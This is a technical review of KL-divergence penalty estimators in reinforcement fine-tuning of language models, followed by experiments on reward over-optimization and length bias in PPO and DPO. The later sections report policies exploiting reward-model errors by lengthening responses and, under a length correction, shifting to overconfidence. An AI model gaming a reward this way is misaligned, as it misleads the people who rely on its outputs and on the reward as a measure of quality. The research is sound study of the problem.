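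Tang and Munos began with a problem with 100 possible responses that aren't divided into tokens. They drew the reference model's logits (log-probabilities before normalization) at random, then added a second random draw to get the policy's logits. This makes the KL divergence between the two roughly half a nat. With only 100 responses, they could compute the exact gradient and compare each estimate with it. Most runs used four samples per update, and they repeated every experiment 100 times.

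As the number of samples increased, the error of the correct reverse-KL gradient kept shrinking, while the errors of $k_1$ and $k_3$ in the loss levelled off. With the reward removed, the correct gradient moved the policy back toward the reference about as well as the exact gradient did. Using $k_3$ in the loss also reduced the reverse KL, but more slowly. Using $k_1$ in the loss increased it, because the updates average zero but still move the parameters at random.

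The last test combined a random reward with the penalty and started from the reference model. With the correct gradient, the policy moved towards the tilted distribution and ended closer to it with 16 or 64 samples per update than with four. With $k_1$ or $k_3$ in the loss, the policy ended no closer than it began. More samples did not help $k_3$, because the policy was converging to the forward-KL optimum instead.

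Training on the reward can leave a policy as far from the optimum as the untrained model. Similarly, in the three-response example, the base model produces BD too rarely and is 0.18 nats from the tilted distribution, while the forward-KL optimum produces it too often and is 0.16 nats away.

Shah and colleagues tested the estimators on a model that writes a fixed number of zeros and ones, which can reveal errors from token order that a problem without tokens can't. If the model has written $c$ ones so far, it writes another with probability $\sigma(a + bc)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so each token affects all later ones. The exact gradient with respect to $a$ and $b$ is known. In 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each, only $k_1$ in the reward had low bias. $k_3$ had high bias and high variance in both placements, and its bias was larger in the reward than in the loss. $k_1$ in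 the loss had relatively low variance, but its estimates centered on the wrong value. These results confirm the algebra for sequences of fixed length, but the experiment didn't include variable-length sequences or training.

### A language model that stays near its reference

Tang and Munos next trained the 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. A response earned a reward if its answer matched the known one. They plotted training reward against the sequence-level KL from the starting model, so a better method reaches the same reward at a lower KL.

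Putting $k_1$ in the loss gave the worst tradeoff at every $\beta$, as expected of a penalty with no effect. But $k_3$ in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar curves. Tang and Munos speculate that the policy stayed so close to the reference model that the two directions of the KL were almost equal. The earlier one-token example supports this, since the forward and reverse gradients were almost equal near the reference model and differed by a third further away.

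The later-token terms that a per-token loss omits also matter less when the policy is close to the reference model. If every change in the policy's probabilities is halved, a token's own log-ratio roughly halves, but the KL at each later token falls to about a quarter. These KLs can still add up in a long response, which can contain thousands of them.

This experiment closely resembles ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning. Its main limitation is that the plotted comparison uses $\beta = 0.001$, so one correct answer offsets 1,000 nats of divergence and the penalty has little influence in either form. The plot also doesn't show whether equal coefficients have equal effects, because two methods can trace the same curve even when one has moved much further along it.

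### Distillation from a larger model

Tang and Munos studied a large divergence by using the 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the reference and training the 8-billion-parameter one to match it, with no reward. In this method, called on-policy distillation, the small model writes the responses and training reduces its KL from the large model on them.

Here, with a separate loss at each token, the correct per-token gradient steadily reduced the sequence-level KL, while $k_3$ barely reduced it. The full sequence-level gradient, which includes each token's effect on later ones, reduced it faster than any per-token loss. Subtracting the other responses' average, or dropping the log-ratios of earlier tokens, made it faster still. The sequence-level gradient's improvement over the per-token losses is the most direct evidence that the terms they omit matter in a real language model.

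The experiment is weaker evidence about the direction of the KL, because $k_3$ in the loss also has a noisier gradient when the models are far apart. Suppose the large model gives a token probability 0.5 and the small one gives it 0.01. The small model samples the token about once in a hundred tries, and $k_3$ then multiplies the gradient of the token's log-probability by −49, compared with −3.9 for the log-ratio. With four responses per prompt, most updates contain no such token. $k_3$'s slow progress could come from this noise as well as from the different objective.

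Distillation also differs from ordinary fine-tuning in ways besides the size of the divergence. It has no reward, the policy starts far from the reference instead of identical to it, and a small model may be unable to match a large one.

### Four configurations on two models

Shah and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison on language models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 7,500 MATH problems, with $k_1$ or $k_3$ in the reward or the loss and $\beta$ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. Every update used fresh samples, with five responses per prompt and at most 1,024 tokens per response.

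The algorithm was REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which subtracts from each response's reward the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation. That division may have contributed to the collapses in Yao and colleagues' runs with the penalty in the reward.

| Configuration | Average gradient of the penalty | Outcome of training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Reverse KL over whole responses | Stable, highest accuracy |
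| $k_1$ in the loss | Zero | Often unstable, otherwise similar to no penalty |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Reverse KL minus the per-token forward KLs | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| $k_3$ in the loss | Per-token forward KLs | Stable, lower accuracy |

#### Instability with $k_1$ in the loss

With $k_1$ in the loss, Llama's training was unstable at every $\beta$ except 0.1. Qwen's was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1. (The paper's text and a figure caption conflict about Qwen at 0.1.) Shah and colleagues suggest that the added noise causes the instability.

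Some algebra makes this more concrete. For a token in a response with advantage $A$, the reward contributes $-A\,\nabla\log\pi$ to the gradient of the loss, and $k_1$ contributes $\beta\,\nabla\log\pi$. The sum is

$$-(A - \beta)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Putting $k_1$ in the loss is therefore the same as subtracting $\beta$ from every advantage. If two of five responses are correct, RLOO gives the correct ones an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.5. With $\beta = 1$, these become −0.25 and −1.5, so the update lowers the probability of all five responses, including the correct ones. The effect of subtracting $\beta$ cancels out over infinitely many samples, but not over five.

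If this explanation is right, a larger $\beta$ should make training less stable. Qwen's results at the smallest and largest $\beta$ fit that prediction, but Llama was unstable at $\beta = 0.05$ and stable at $\beta = 0.1$, so differences between individual runs probably matter too.

#### The two stable configurations

Shah and colleagues compared the two stable configurations on five tests after 250 training steps. The two in-domain tests were MATH500, a sample of MATH problems, and MATH², a set of harder ones. The other three were the college physics, chemistry and biology parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The accuracies are means over 32 answers per question and three seeds.

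$k_1$ in the reward outperformed $k_3$ in the loss on every test for both models. For Qwen at $\beta = 0.05$, the average relative gain was 6.21% in-domain and 19.06% out-of-domain. A relative gain of 19.06% would raise an accuracy of 50% to about 59.5%. Llama gained more in-domain (15.94%) than out-of-domain (3.65%), so the results don't support a general claim that the correct gradient mainly helps a model on unfamiliar tasks.

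Both configurations performed better at smaller $\beta$, which complicates the comparison because the same coefficient can restrain the policy more under one penalty than under the other. Suppose the base model solves a problem half the time and $\beta = 0.3$. A policy matching the tilted distribution solves it 97% of the time, but the optimum under a forward-KL penalty on whole responses solves it only 87% of the time. These figures are only a guide, because $k_3$ in the loss penalizes tokens separately. Some of the lower accuracy with $k_3$ in the loss could still come from an effectively stronger penalty, and a smaller $\beta$ might remove that part of the gap.

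Shah and colleagues examined the trained models to explain the difference in accuracy. The forward KL from the reference stayed lower with $k_3$ in the loss, as expected from a penalty on the forward KL, and entropy was lower with $k_1$ in the reward. They conclude that neither measurement directly explains the difference. Entropy might still contribute, because they sampled the test answers at temperature 1. At that temperature, a policy with lower entropy makes fewer mistakes from unlikely tokens, even if its most likely answers are no better. Repeating the tests at a lower temperature would check this.

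#### The same estimator in both places

In another experiment, which better isolates the effect of the gradient, Shah and colleagues trained Qwen with the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which gives the correct gradient on fresh samples. They tested $k_1$ and $k_3$ this way for 150 steps at $\beta = 0.1$. Both runs performed much like $k_1$ in the reward alone, and all three did better than $k_3$ in the loss alone. The best in-domain results came from $k_1$ in the reward alone, and the best out-of-domain results came from $k_3$ in both places.

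Using $k_3$ only in the reward led to collapse, using it only in the loss did moderately well, and using it in both did well. This is strong evidence that the problem is the missing half of the gradient, not the $k_3$ formula. It doesn't show which part of that half matters, because adding $k_3$ to the reward both changes the direction of the KL and restores the effect on later tokens.

Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to predict a program's output from its input, or the reverse, without running the program. With $\beta = 0.1$, using $k_1$ in the loss or $k_3$ in the reward again tended to hurt performance. The result was less favourable to penalties in general than on the previous task, because the best run had no penalty.

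### Training on older samples

Large training systems often generate responses and update the policy at the same time, so the samples come from a policy several updates old. None of the four configurations then gives an unbiased gradient of the sequence-level KL. Shah and colleagues tested them on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with $\beta = 0.005$ and three levels of delay. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at the middle level of delay.

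Training was stable both with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss. It was unstable with the other two configurations and with no penalty. On the final tests of the MATH models, $k_1$ in the reward again did better on every task. These runs are close to current large-scale practice, and they show the benefit of a penalty more clearly than the runs on fresh samples. But whether a gradient is biased can't by itself explain the ranking of the configurations, since all four gradients are biased here.

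For $k_1$ in the loss, older samples make the problem systematic. If the samples come from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and the penalty has no importance ratio,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\nabla \log \pi\right] = -\nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi).$$

This is no longer zero once the two policies differ. A step that reduces the loss increases $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi)$, so the term intended as a penalty pushes the policy away from $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Shah and colleagues found that training with $k_1$ in the loss or $k_3$ in the reward became less stable when they split each batch into several updates, whereas training with $k_1$ in the reward remained stable with four updates per batch.

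### Two correct gradients with different noise

None of the comparisons so far separ​ates errors in the average gradient from noise. Amini and colleagues isolated the effect of noise by comparing the ordinary whole-response $k_1$ estimator with their less noisy Rao–Blackwellized version, which estimates the same gradient.

They used RLOO to fine-tune a GPT-2 model, already trained on film reviews, to write positive ones. A sentiment classifier provided the reward. Final reward and KL varied widely across the five runs with the ordinary gradient, while all five runs with the less noisy gradient reached a high reward at a moderate KL.

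Amini and colleagues then trained 18 models with each estimator at values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. They identified the Pareto front, which is the set of models for which no other model had both a higher reward and a lower KL. Models trained with the less noisy estimator made up 76% of the front, and 95% of the models on it with a KL below 5 nats. Both shares were statistically significant in a permutation test.

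This setup is ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning on a small scale, with a learned reward and short texts. Comparing models on a reward–KL front avoids the problem that the same KL coefficient can have different effects under different estimators. Noise in the sequence-level gradient grows with response length, so the benefit might be larger for long reasoning, but that extrapolates from results on GPT-2.

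### $k_3$ on whole sequences in diffusion models

A diffusion language model starts with masked text and fills in the tokens over several steps, in no fixed order, so the probability of a response is not a simple product of next-token probabilities. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) replace the log-probability of a response with the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds it. They estimate the ELBO by masking random parts of the response and checking how well the model predicts them. Each estimate in their main experiments uses only two such samples.

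One experiment compared $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ in the loss on Sudoku puzzles, with each formula applied once to the whole sequence. With $k_2$, training was stable and reached the highest reward. With $k_3$, the penalty and its gradient had rare, extreme spikes, and the reward stayed low. With $k_1$, the reward rose at first and then fell to zero midway through training.

The spikes come from the probability ratio in $k_3$, which here also magnifies random error in the ELBO estimates. Ordinary fine-tuning adds up $k_3$ over tokens instead of applying it to the whole response, so the experiment is not evidence against that practice. It confirms in training what the calculations predicted for the whole-response version. (The paper's appendix also prints $k_3$ with the ratio inverted, although the main text has the correct formula.)

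Ou and colleagues attribute the collapse with $k_1$ to the lack of any constraint. Their general setup uses eight updates per batch, so the penalty may also have pushed the policy away from recent versions of itself, as in the calculation above. The measured KL fell below zero, which is possible because the difference between two lower bounds is not a true log-ratio.

### Forward KL with a moving reference

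*CRISP* (2026) is a method for shortening a model's reasoning. The teacher is a copy of the model with an instruction to be concise, and the student is the same model without it. The student writes solutions to mathematics problems, and training reduces the per-token reverse KL between student and teacher on those solutions, without a reward. Every 50 steps, the student's parameters replace the teacher's, so the teacher becomes more concise as the student does.

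On Qwen3-8B, training with the reverse KL shortened answers to MATH-500 problems by 31.6% after 99 steps, and accuracy stayed at 95.7%. Training with the forward KL on the same kind of samples collapsed within about 100 steps. Accuracy fell almost to zero, and responses grew until they reached the token limit, even though the teacher was instructed to be brief.

The result is relevant because $k_3$ in the loss penalizes, on average, the forward KL at prefixes sampled from the policy. In Shah and colleagues' runs, however, that penalty was stable for 250 steps. Their reference model was fixed at the starting model, and training also optimized a reward. *CRISP* attributes the collapse to combining the forward KL with a teacher that is an outdated copy of the student.

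A moving teacher can also destabilize the reverse KL. When the teacher changed after every step, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 60.8% and responses became longer. With a teacher that had not yet changed by step 99, accuracy was 95.1% and responses were 18% shorter. The collapse with the forward KL is therefore more of a concern for recipes that periodically reset the reference model than for those that keep it frozen.

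The program differentiates each per-token KL separately, so its penalty, like other per-token losses, doesn't discourage length itself. The training step may therefore also have failed to limit response length.

### Why the results differ

Tang and Munos found almost no difference between using $k_3$ in the loss and using the correct gradient when training on MATH. Shah and colleagues found a consistent difference with the same training problems and a model from the same family. The experiments differed in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

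Tang and Munos's explanation is the size of the divergence. The exact calculations and the contrast with distillation support this, but distillation also changed the reference model and removed the reward. No experiment here varied only the size of the divergence. The relevant measure of size is also uncertain. If a sequence-level KL of 20 nats is spread evenly over 5,000 tokens, the choice of estimator makes little difference, but it could make a large one if the KL is concentrated on 30 decisive tokens.

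A second difference is $\beta$, which was 0.001 in Tang and Munos's plotted comparison and between 0.05 and 1 in Shah and colleagues' runs on fresh samples. A larger $\beta$ gives the penalty's gradient more weight relative to the reward's, but it also keeps the policy closer to the reference model, where the two penalty gradients agree, so its net effect is hard to predict. Shah and colleagues varied $\beta$, and $k_1$ in the reward stayed ahead throughout. It was also ahead in their MATH runs on older samples, which used the same settings as the Countdown runs, including a $\beta$ of 0.005. So a large $\beta$ is probably not necessary for a difference to appear, although the age of the samples may have contributed to the difference in the MATH runs.

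Tang and Munos expect the choice of divergence to matter more in long runs, where the policy can move far from the reference, but they don't test this. Shah and colleagues' results show that a difference can appear within 150 steps, but not whether it would grow, shrink or stay the same over thousands.

The choice of test explains only part of the disagreement. Tang and Munos measured reward on the training problems, whereas Shah and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out ones. For Qwen, most of the difference was on subjects outside the training data, so a plot of training reward would not show it. But Llama's larger gain was on mathematics.

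The two studies also differ in that Tang and Munos compared rewards at the same KL, while Shah and colleagues compared accuracies at the same $\beta$. Both results would follow if the two penalties gave the same performance at any given KL, but training with $k_3$ in the loss ended at a lower KL for the same $\beta$. The lower forward KL in Shah and colleagues' $k_3$ runs is consistent with this explanation. It would be wrong if $k_1$ in the reward still gave higher held-out accuracy at the same sequence-level KL, but neither study reports that comparison.

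## Training experiments on reward over-optimization and response length

Most of the runs that compared estimators used rewards that a program can check. With a learned reward, a policy can reach the exact optimum of its penalized objective and still write worse responses, because that optimum depends partly on the reward model's errors. Several groups have tracked how response quality changes as a policy moves away from its reference model. The error they describe most often is that reward models score longer responses higher.

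### Gold and proxy reward models

Human judgments are too expensive to collect throughout many training runs, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. Its score served as the true reward, which they could compute for any response. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as better, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against a proxy with either PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling.

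As the KL from the starting model grew, the proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the curves that fit the gold reward best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues found these forms by trial, not by derivation. They did test the best-of-$n$ curve as a prediction, by fixing its form on data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats) and then sampling up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats). The curve for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't hold very close to the starting model.

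According to these formulas, best-of-$n$ sampling loses all its gains in gold reward at four times the KL where that reward peaks. For reinforcement learning, the factor is $e^2 \approx 7.4$. This agrees with the team's observation that reinforcement learning uses much more KL than best-of-$n$ both to improve and to over-optimize. They conclude that KL is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimize.

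Larger proxies had smaller values of $b$, meaning a weaker decline. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Policy size mattered little, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

#### The effect of the KL penalty

None of these PPO runs used a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient in separate runs. At any given KL, a penalty raised the proxy reward but left the gold reward unchanged. The penalty made runs settle at a lower KL, so its effect on gold reward was like that of stopping training early.

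The theory predicts the rise in proxy reward. The tilted distribution maximizes the regularized objective, so no policy with the same KL can have a higher proxy reward. The objective doesn't include the gold reward, so a policy that gets more proxy reward per nat of KL may be getting it from the proxy's errors.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. It comes from one policy size and one proxy size. PPO's clipping already slows the drift from the starting model indirectly, and they don't know why it seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty.

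They also work out the case where the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent, normally distributed error with the same variance as the gold reward. Each extra unit of proxy reward would then bring half a unit of gold reward on average, however far optimization goes, so the gold reward would never fall. The observed decline must therefore have another cause, such as a heavy-tailed error or one that depends on the response.

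Length is one of their examples of such an error. If longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, the model may keep rewarding extra length after it has stopped helping. In other experiments of this kind, the team had seen policies produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

### Later tests of the over-optimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. Instead of the gold reward, they used GPT-4's preferences between the models' summaries and human-written ones. With large KL budgets, performance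 often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL. A quadratic in $d$ fit about as well as the formula, so the general shape carried over to DPO, but the data don't favour its logarithmic form. Larger models over-optimized less, and the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This doesn't conflict with the earlier result on policy size, because in DPO the policy also acts as the reward model, and larger reward models were also more robust in the earlier work.

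Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the rewards of different responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the gold reward can rise by at most

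$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The policy can only select responses that the comparisons have revealed to be good, so a budget far above $\log(1+2pM)$ brings no further gain. With $p = 1$, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this ceiling by only 37%.

The study tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and a line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, a difference that is not statistically significant. With noise-free labels, the square-root form fit significantly better for the two larger proxies. The results were similar for best-of-$n$ sampling and for an approximation to the tilted distribution that reweights 8,192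 samples per prompt. The study didn't train any policies by reinforcement learning.

The theory explains why the gold reward stops rising, but not why it falls. Its proxy is the average gold reward given the comparisons, so the policy's expected gold and proxy rewards are always equal. The gold reward can fall only if the proxy inaccurately scores the responses it favors. Neither of these studies repeats the comparison of PPO with and without a KL penalty, so they don't show how general the early-stopping result is.

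### How much of the reward gain comes from length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of the improvement from PPO comes from longer responses. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama models with a penalty coefficient of 0.04 and reward models trained on three datasets:

- WebGPT has questions that call for long answers, with human preferences between the answers.
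- Stack has technical questions from Stack Exchange, with preferences inferred from upvotes.
- RLCD has conversations in which a language model wrote both the better and the worse response, following different instructions.

PPO lengthened the average response from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To separate length from other changes, the team sorted responses from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide. They averaged the rise in reward within each bucket, weighted by the number of responses in it, and divided this average by the overall rise in reward. The ratio would be zero if training only shifted responses from short buckets to long ones.

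The share of the reward gain not due to length was 2.0% on WebGPT, 53.4% on Stack and 27.2% on RLCD. Stack's share is higher partly because its responses were already close to the length limit before training and had little room to grow. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few responses from before and after training fell into the same length buckets, which left little data to compare. A less optimized policy with more overlap gave 15.1%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

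#### A reward for length alone

The team next replaced the reward model with the formula $1 - |T/L - 1|$, which depends only on the number of tokens $T$ and is highest at a target length $L$. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Simulated annotators built from OpenAI models compared each policy's responses with those of the model before PPO.

| Policy | WebGPT: mean tokens, win rate | Stack | RLCD |
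|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| Length-only reward with KL penalty | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| Length-only reward without KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of 8 samples, no PPO | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

A reward based only on length nearly matched the learned reward on WebGPT and slightly exceeded it on the other two datasets. The simulated annotators may favour long answers, but this can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight samples produced longer responses than the length-only policy and a much lower win rate.

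Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty prevents the policy from lengthening its answers through repetition, so it has to learn to write more descriptive ones. At the exact optimum, the policy would not learn this, because a length-only reward changes only the policy's distribution of lengths. The higher win rate must therefore come from how the policy chooses lengths for different prompts, or from training that did not reach the optimum.

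On RLCD, the KL penalty raised the win rate from 51% to 64%. The run without a penalty produced responses 65 tokens longer and had probably moved much further from the starting model, so stopping it earlier might have given a similar win rate. The result may therefore be consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty doesn't improve gold reward at a given KL.

### A larger penalty coefficient

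Raising the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12 had different effects on the three datasets. On WebGPT, average length fell from 230 to 120 tokens, close to the 100 tokens before training, and the reward fell from 0.25 to −0.06. On Stack, length fell only from 257 to 250 tokens. On RLCD, length rose slightly, from 94 to 97 tokens, and the reward fell from 5.50 to 5.20. Training did not converge with coefficients above 0.12.

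A KL penalty limits how much longer responses become, because a policy that writes longer responses differs from the reference model. But if the reward rises with length, the exponential tilt derived earlier shifts probability toward longer responses, and a larger $\beta$ weakens this shift but does not remove it.

The KL penalty can be a weak limit on length, as a rough calculation shows. Standard PPO on WebGPT raised the reward by 0.70 and the average length from 100 to 230 tokens. If the policy had the same chance of stopping at every token, and training changed only that chance, the longer responses would add about 0.47 nats of KL divergence. The penalty would be 0.02 at $\beta = 0.04$ and 0.06 at $\beta = 0.12$. Cancelling the whole reward gain would require a $\beta$ of about 1.5, far above the range in which training worked.

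The calculation understates the actual KL, because the policy must also learn what to generate in the extra tokens and PPO changes much else. Still, it suggests that the WebGPT responses at $\beta = 0.12$ were shorter mainly because the policy had learned less, as it would have with early stopping. The remaining gain supports this, since length still accounted for most of it on WebGPT and RLCD. With the larger coefficient, the share not due to length was 15.1% on WebGPT, 19.1% on RLCD and 56.5% on Stack.

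### The source of the length bias

Singhal and colleagues trace the main cause to the reward models. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The preference data favors longer responses less strongly. A rule that always picks the longer response agrees with the labels 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD.

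To see how a small imbalance could produce such strong correlations, the researchers tracked the reward models' predictions on each training pair over several passes through the data. On most pairs, the two scores stayed almost equal, so the models had learned little from them. Confident predictions mostly favored the longer response, including most of those that were wrong. The researchers conclude that the models may learn mostly from a small number of easy pairs in which length predicts the label. Reward models with 13 billion parameters were only slightly more accurate.

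In another experiment, the team trained a reward model on preferences about harmlessness, where refusing to answer is often best. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with response length, and PPO against it didn't lengthen responses. This is more direct evidence that neither PPO nor its KL penalty causes the lengthening by itself.

### Balanced data and explicit length penalties

The team tried several remedies in PPO and in the reward model's data. Win rates in the table are against standard PPO. A dash marks a run with no reported result, usually because the reward failed to rise.

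| Setting | WebGPT: mean tokens, win rate | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| $\beta = 0.12$ | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Length penalty in the reward | – | – | 72, 44% |
| No updates on long responses | 127, 48% | – | – |
| Length-balanced preference data | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Mismatched pairs added to the data | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |

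The explicit penalty added $s(1 - T/N)$ to the reward, where $s$ is a running standard deviation of the reward and $N$ is close to the average length before training. It worked only on RLCD, where it shortened responses from 94 to 72 tokens but lowered the win rate to 44%.

Balancing the data means discarding pairs until, for any difference in length, the longer response is preferred as often as the shorter one. On Stack, this removed the correlation between length and reward. The resulting policy wrote shorter responses than the model did before PPO, but the simulated annotators preferred them to those from standard PPO in 57% of comparisons. This is the best evidence that a policy can improve without writing longer responses.

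The same method failed on the other datasets for different reasons. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, which suggests that it had mostly learned length. On RLCD, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so a strong length bias can remain even when the pairs are balanced.

Adding mismatched pairs, in which the worse response answers a different question, reduced the correlation on all three datasets without lowering accuracy. However, the policies still wrote longer responses after PPO than before it, since an optimizer can exploit the correlation that remains.

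### Length in direct preference optimization

DPO learns the same bias without a separate reward model. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, it lengthened responses from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. DPO's implicit reward is $\beta$ times the sum of a response's token log-ratios, so researchers can check directly how much it depends on length.

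Rafailov and colleagues fitted the summed log-ratio as a linear function of length. Length explained more of the variation in small models than in large ones, and more under small KL budgets than under large ones. They suggest that a model with limited capacity or a limited budget relies on simple features. The small-budget result also fits the earlier calculation that doubling the average length needs only about 0.31 nats, since length is one of the few features that a policy can change substantially on a small budget.

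They also tested a correction by Park and colleagues (2024), which adds a length term to the DPO objective. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised length-adjusted win rates, though at low KL the corrected model did worse than standard DPO. Performance still fell at high KL, perhaps more steeply, so length is not the only feature that DPO over-optimizes.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that summing per-token log-ratios adds to the problem. If the preferred response has 400 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and every token has a log-ratio of 0.005, the sums are 2 and 1. The preferred response then has a higher implicit reward only because it is longer. Their method, SamPO, randomly samples the same number of tokens from each response, 200 in this case, and sums only those log-ratios,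 so both sums are 1. They report much less verbosity and improvements of 5% to 12% over DPO.

SamPO can also remove real differences in quality. On average, the random draw multiplies the longer response's sum by the ratio of the shorter length to the longer, so it has the same drawback as averaging log-ratios over tokens. If one decisive token in the 400-token response has a log-ratio of 2 and all the others have 0, SamPO omits that token half the time, whereas standard DPO always includes it, as the formula for the tilted distribution requires.

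The explanation of how the sum causes verbosity is also incomplete. Lu and colleagues say that pairs with inflated rewards contribute more to the gradient. But DPO weights each pair by $\beta\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in implicit reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so the weight shrinks as the gap grows. A long preferred response can still have more influence because its gradient adds up over more tokens. The improvements are stronger evidence that the remedy works than that this explanation is correct.

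### Correcting only for length

Even a successful correction for length can make a policy worse in other ways. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against a learned reward model, using $\beta = 0.02$. In some runs, they subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. Responses became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer of TriviaQA's open-ended questions correctly. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

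Lamparth and colleagues explain this as a shift in what the policy exploits. A reward model can have errors on several related features, such as length, confidence and flattery. When a correction stops the policy from gaining reward through one of these errors, the policy exploits the others more.

However, their penalty was very strong, which allows a simpler explanation. At 4 points per 100 tokens and $\beta = 0.02$, each extra token multiplies a response's weight in the tilted distribution by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. GRPO rescales rewards, so the effect in training was probably weaker, but still large. Such a penalty may lead the model to omit caveats and reasoning because they add tokens, which would also make it sound more confident and answer less accurately. Testing whether confidence rises among responses of equal length would help distinguish the two explanations.

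Lamparth and colleagues' broader argument about evaluation doesn't depend on which explanation is right. Most tests of a length correction use a fixed set of responses. They prove that no score computed on such a set can distinguish a real improvement from a correction that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the evaluator knows the true reward. The difference appears only in the responses of a policy optimized against the corrected reward. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none was published with the evidence needed to show it had removed a bias.

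### KL penalties that shorten responses

A KL term can also push responses to be shorter. In *LenGuard-GPC*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about several images of the same scene. At each token, they measured the KL between the model's next-token distributions with and without a one-sentence hint in the prompt. They summed these values over the response and subtracted 0.005 times the sum from the reward. Because every token adds to the sum, they expected the penalty to cut reasoning too short.

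To prevent this, they added a length bonus. It starts at 0.25 at 160 tokens, rises to 0.30 at 360 tokens, stays there until 768 and then drops to zero. Between 160 and 360 tokens, each extra token adds 0.00025 to the reward, which offsets the penalty on 0.05 nats of KL. The two terms together therefore favour a shorter response if the average KL per token is above 0.05 nats and a longer one if it is below.

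On the MMSI test, accuracy was 32.2% with GRPO alone, 33.5% with the KL term and 36.1% with both the KL term and the bonus. Adding both also shortened the average response from 308 to 262 tokens on MMSI and from 197 to 122 on another test, ViewSpatial. The ViewSpatial average is below the 160 tokens at which the bonus begins, which suggests strong pressure to shorten responses. Tao and colleagues don't report lengths for the run with the KL term alone, so the experiment doesn't measure that pressure directly.

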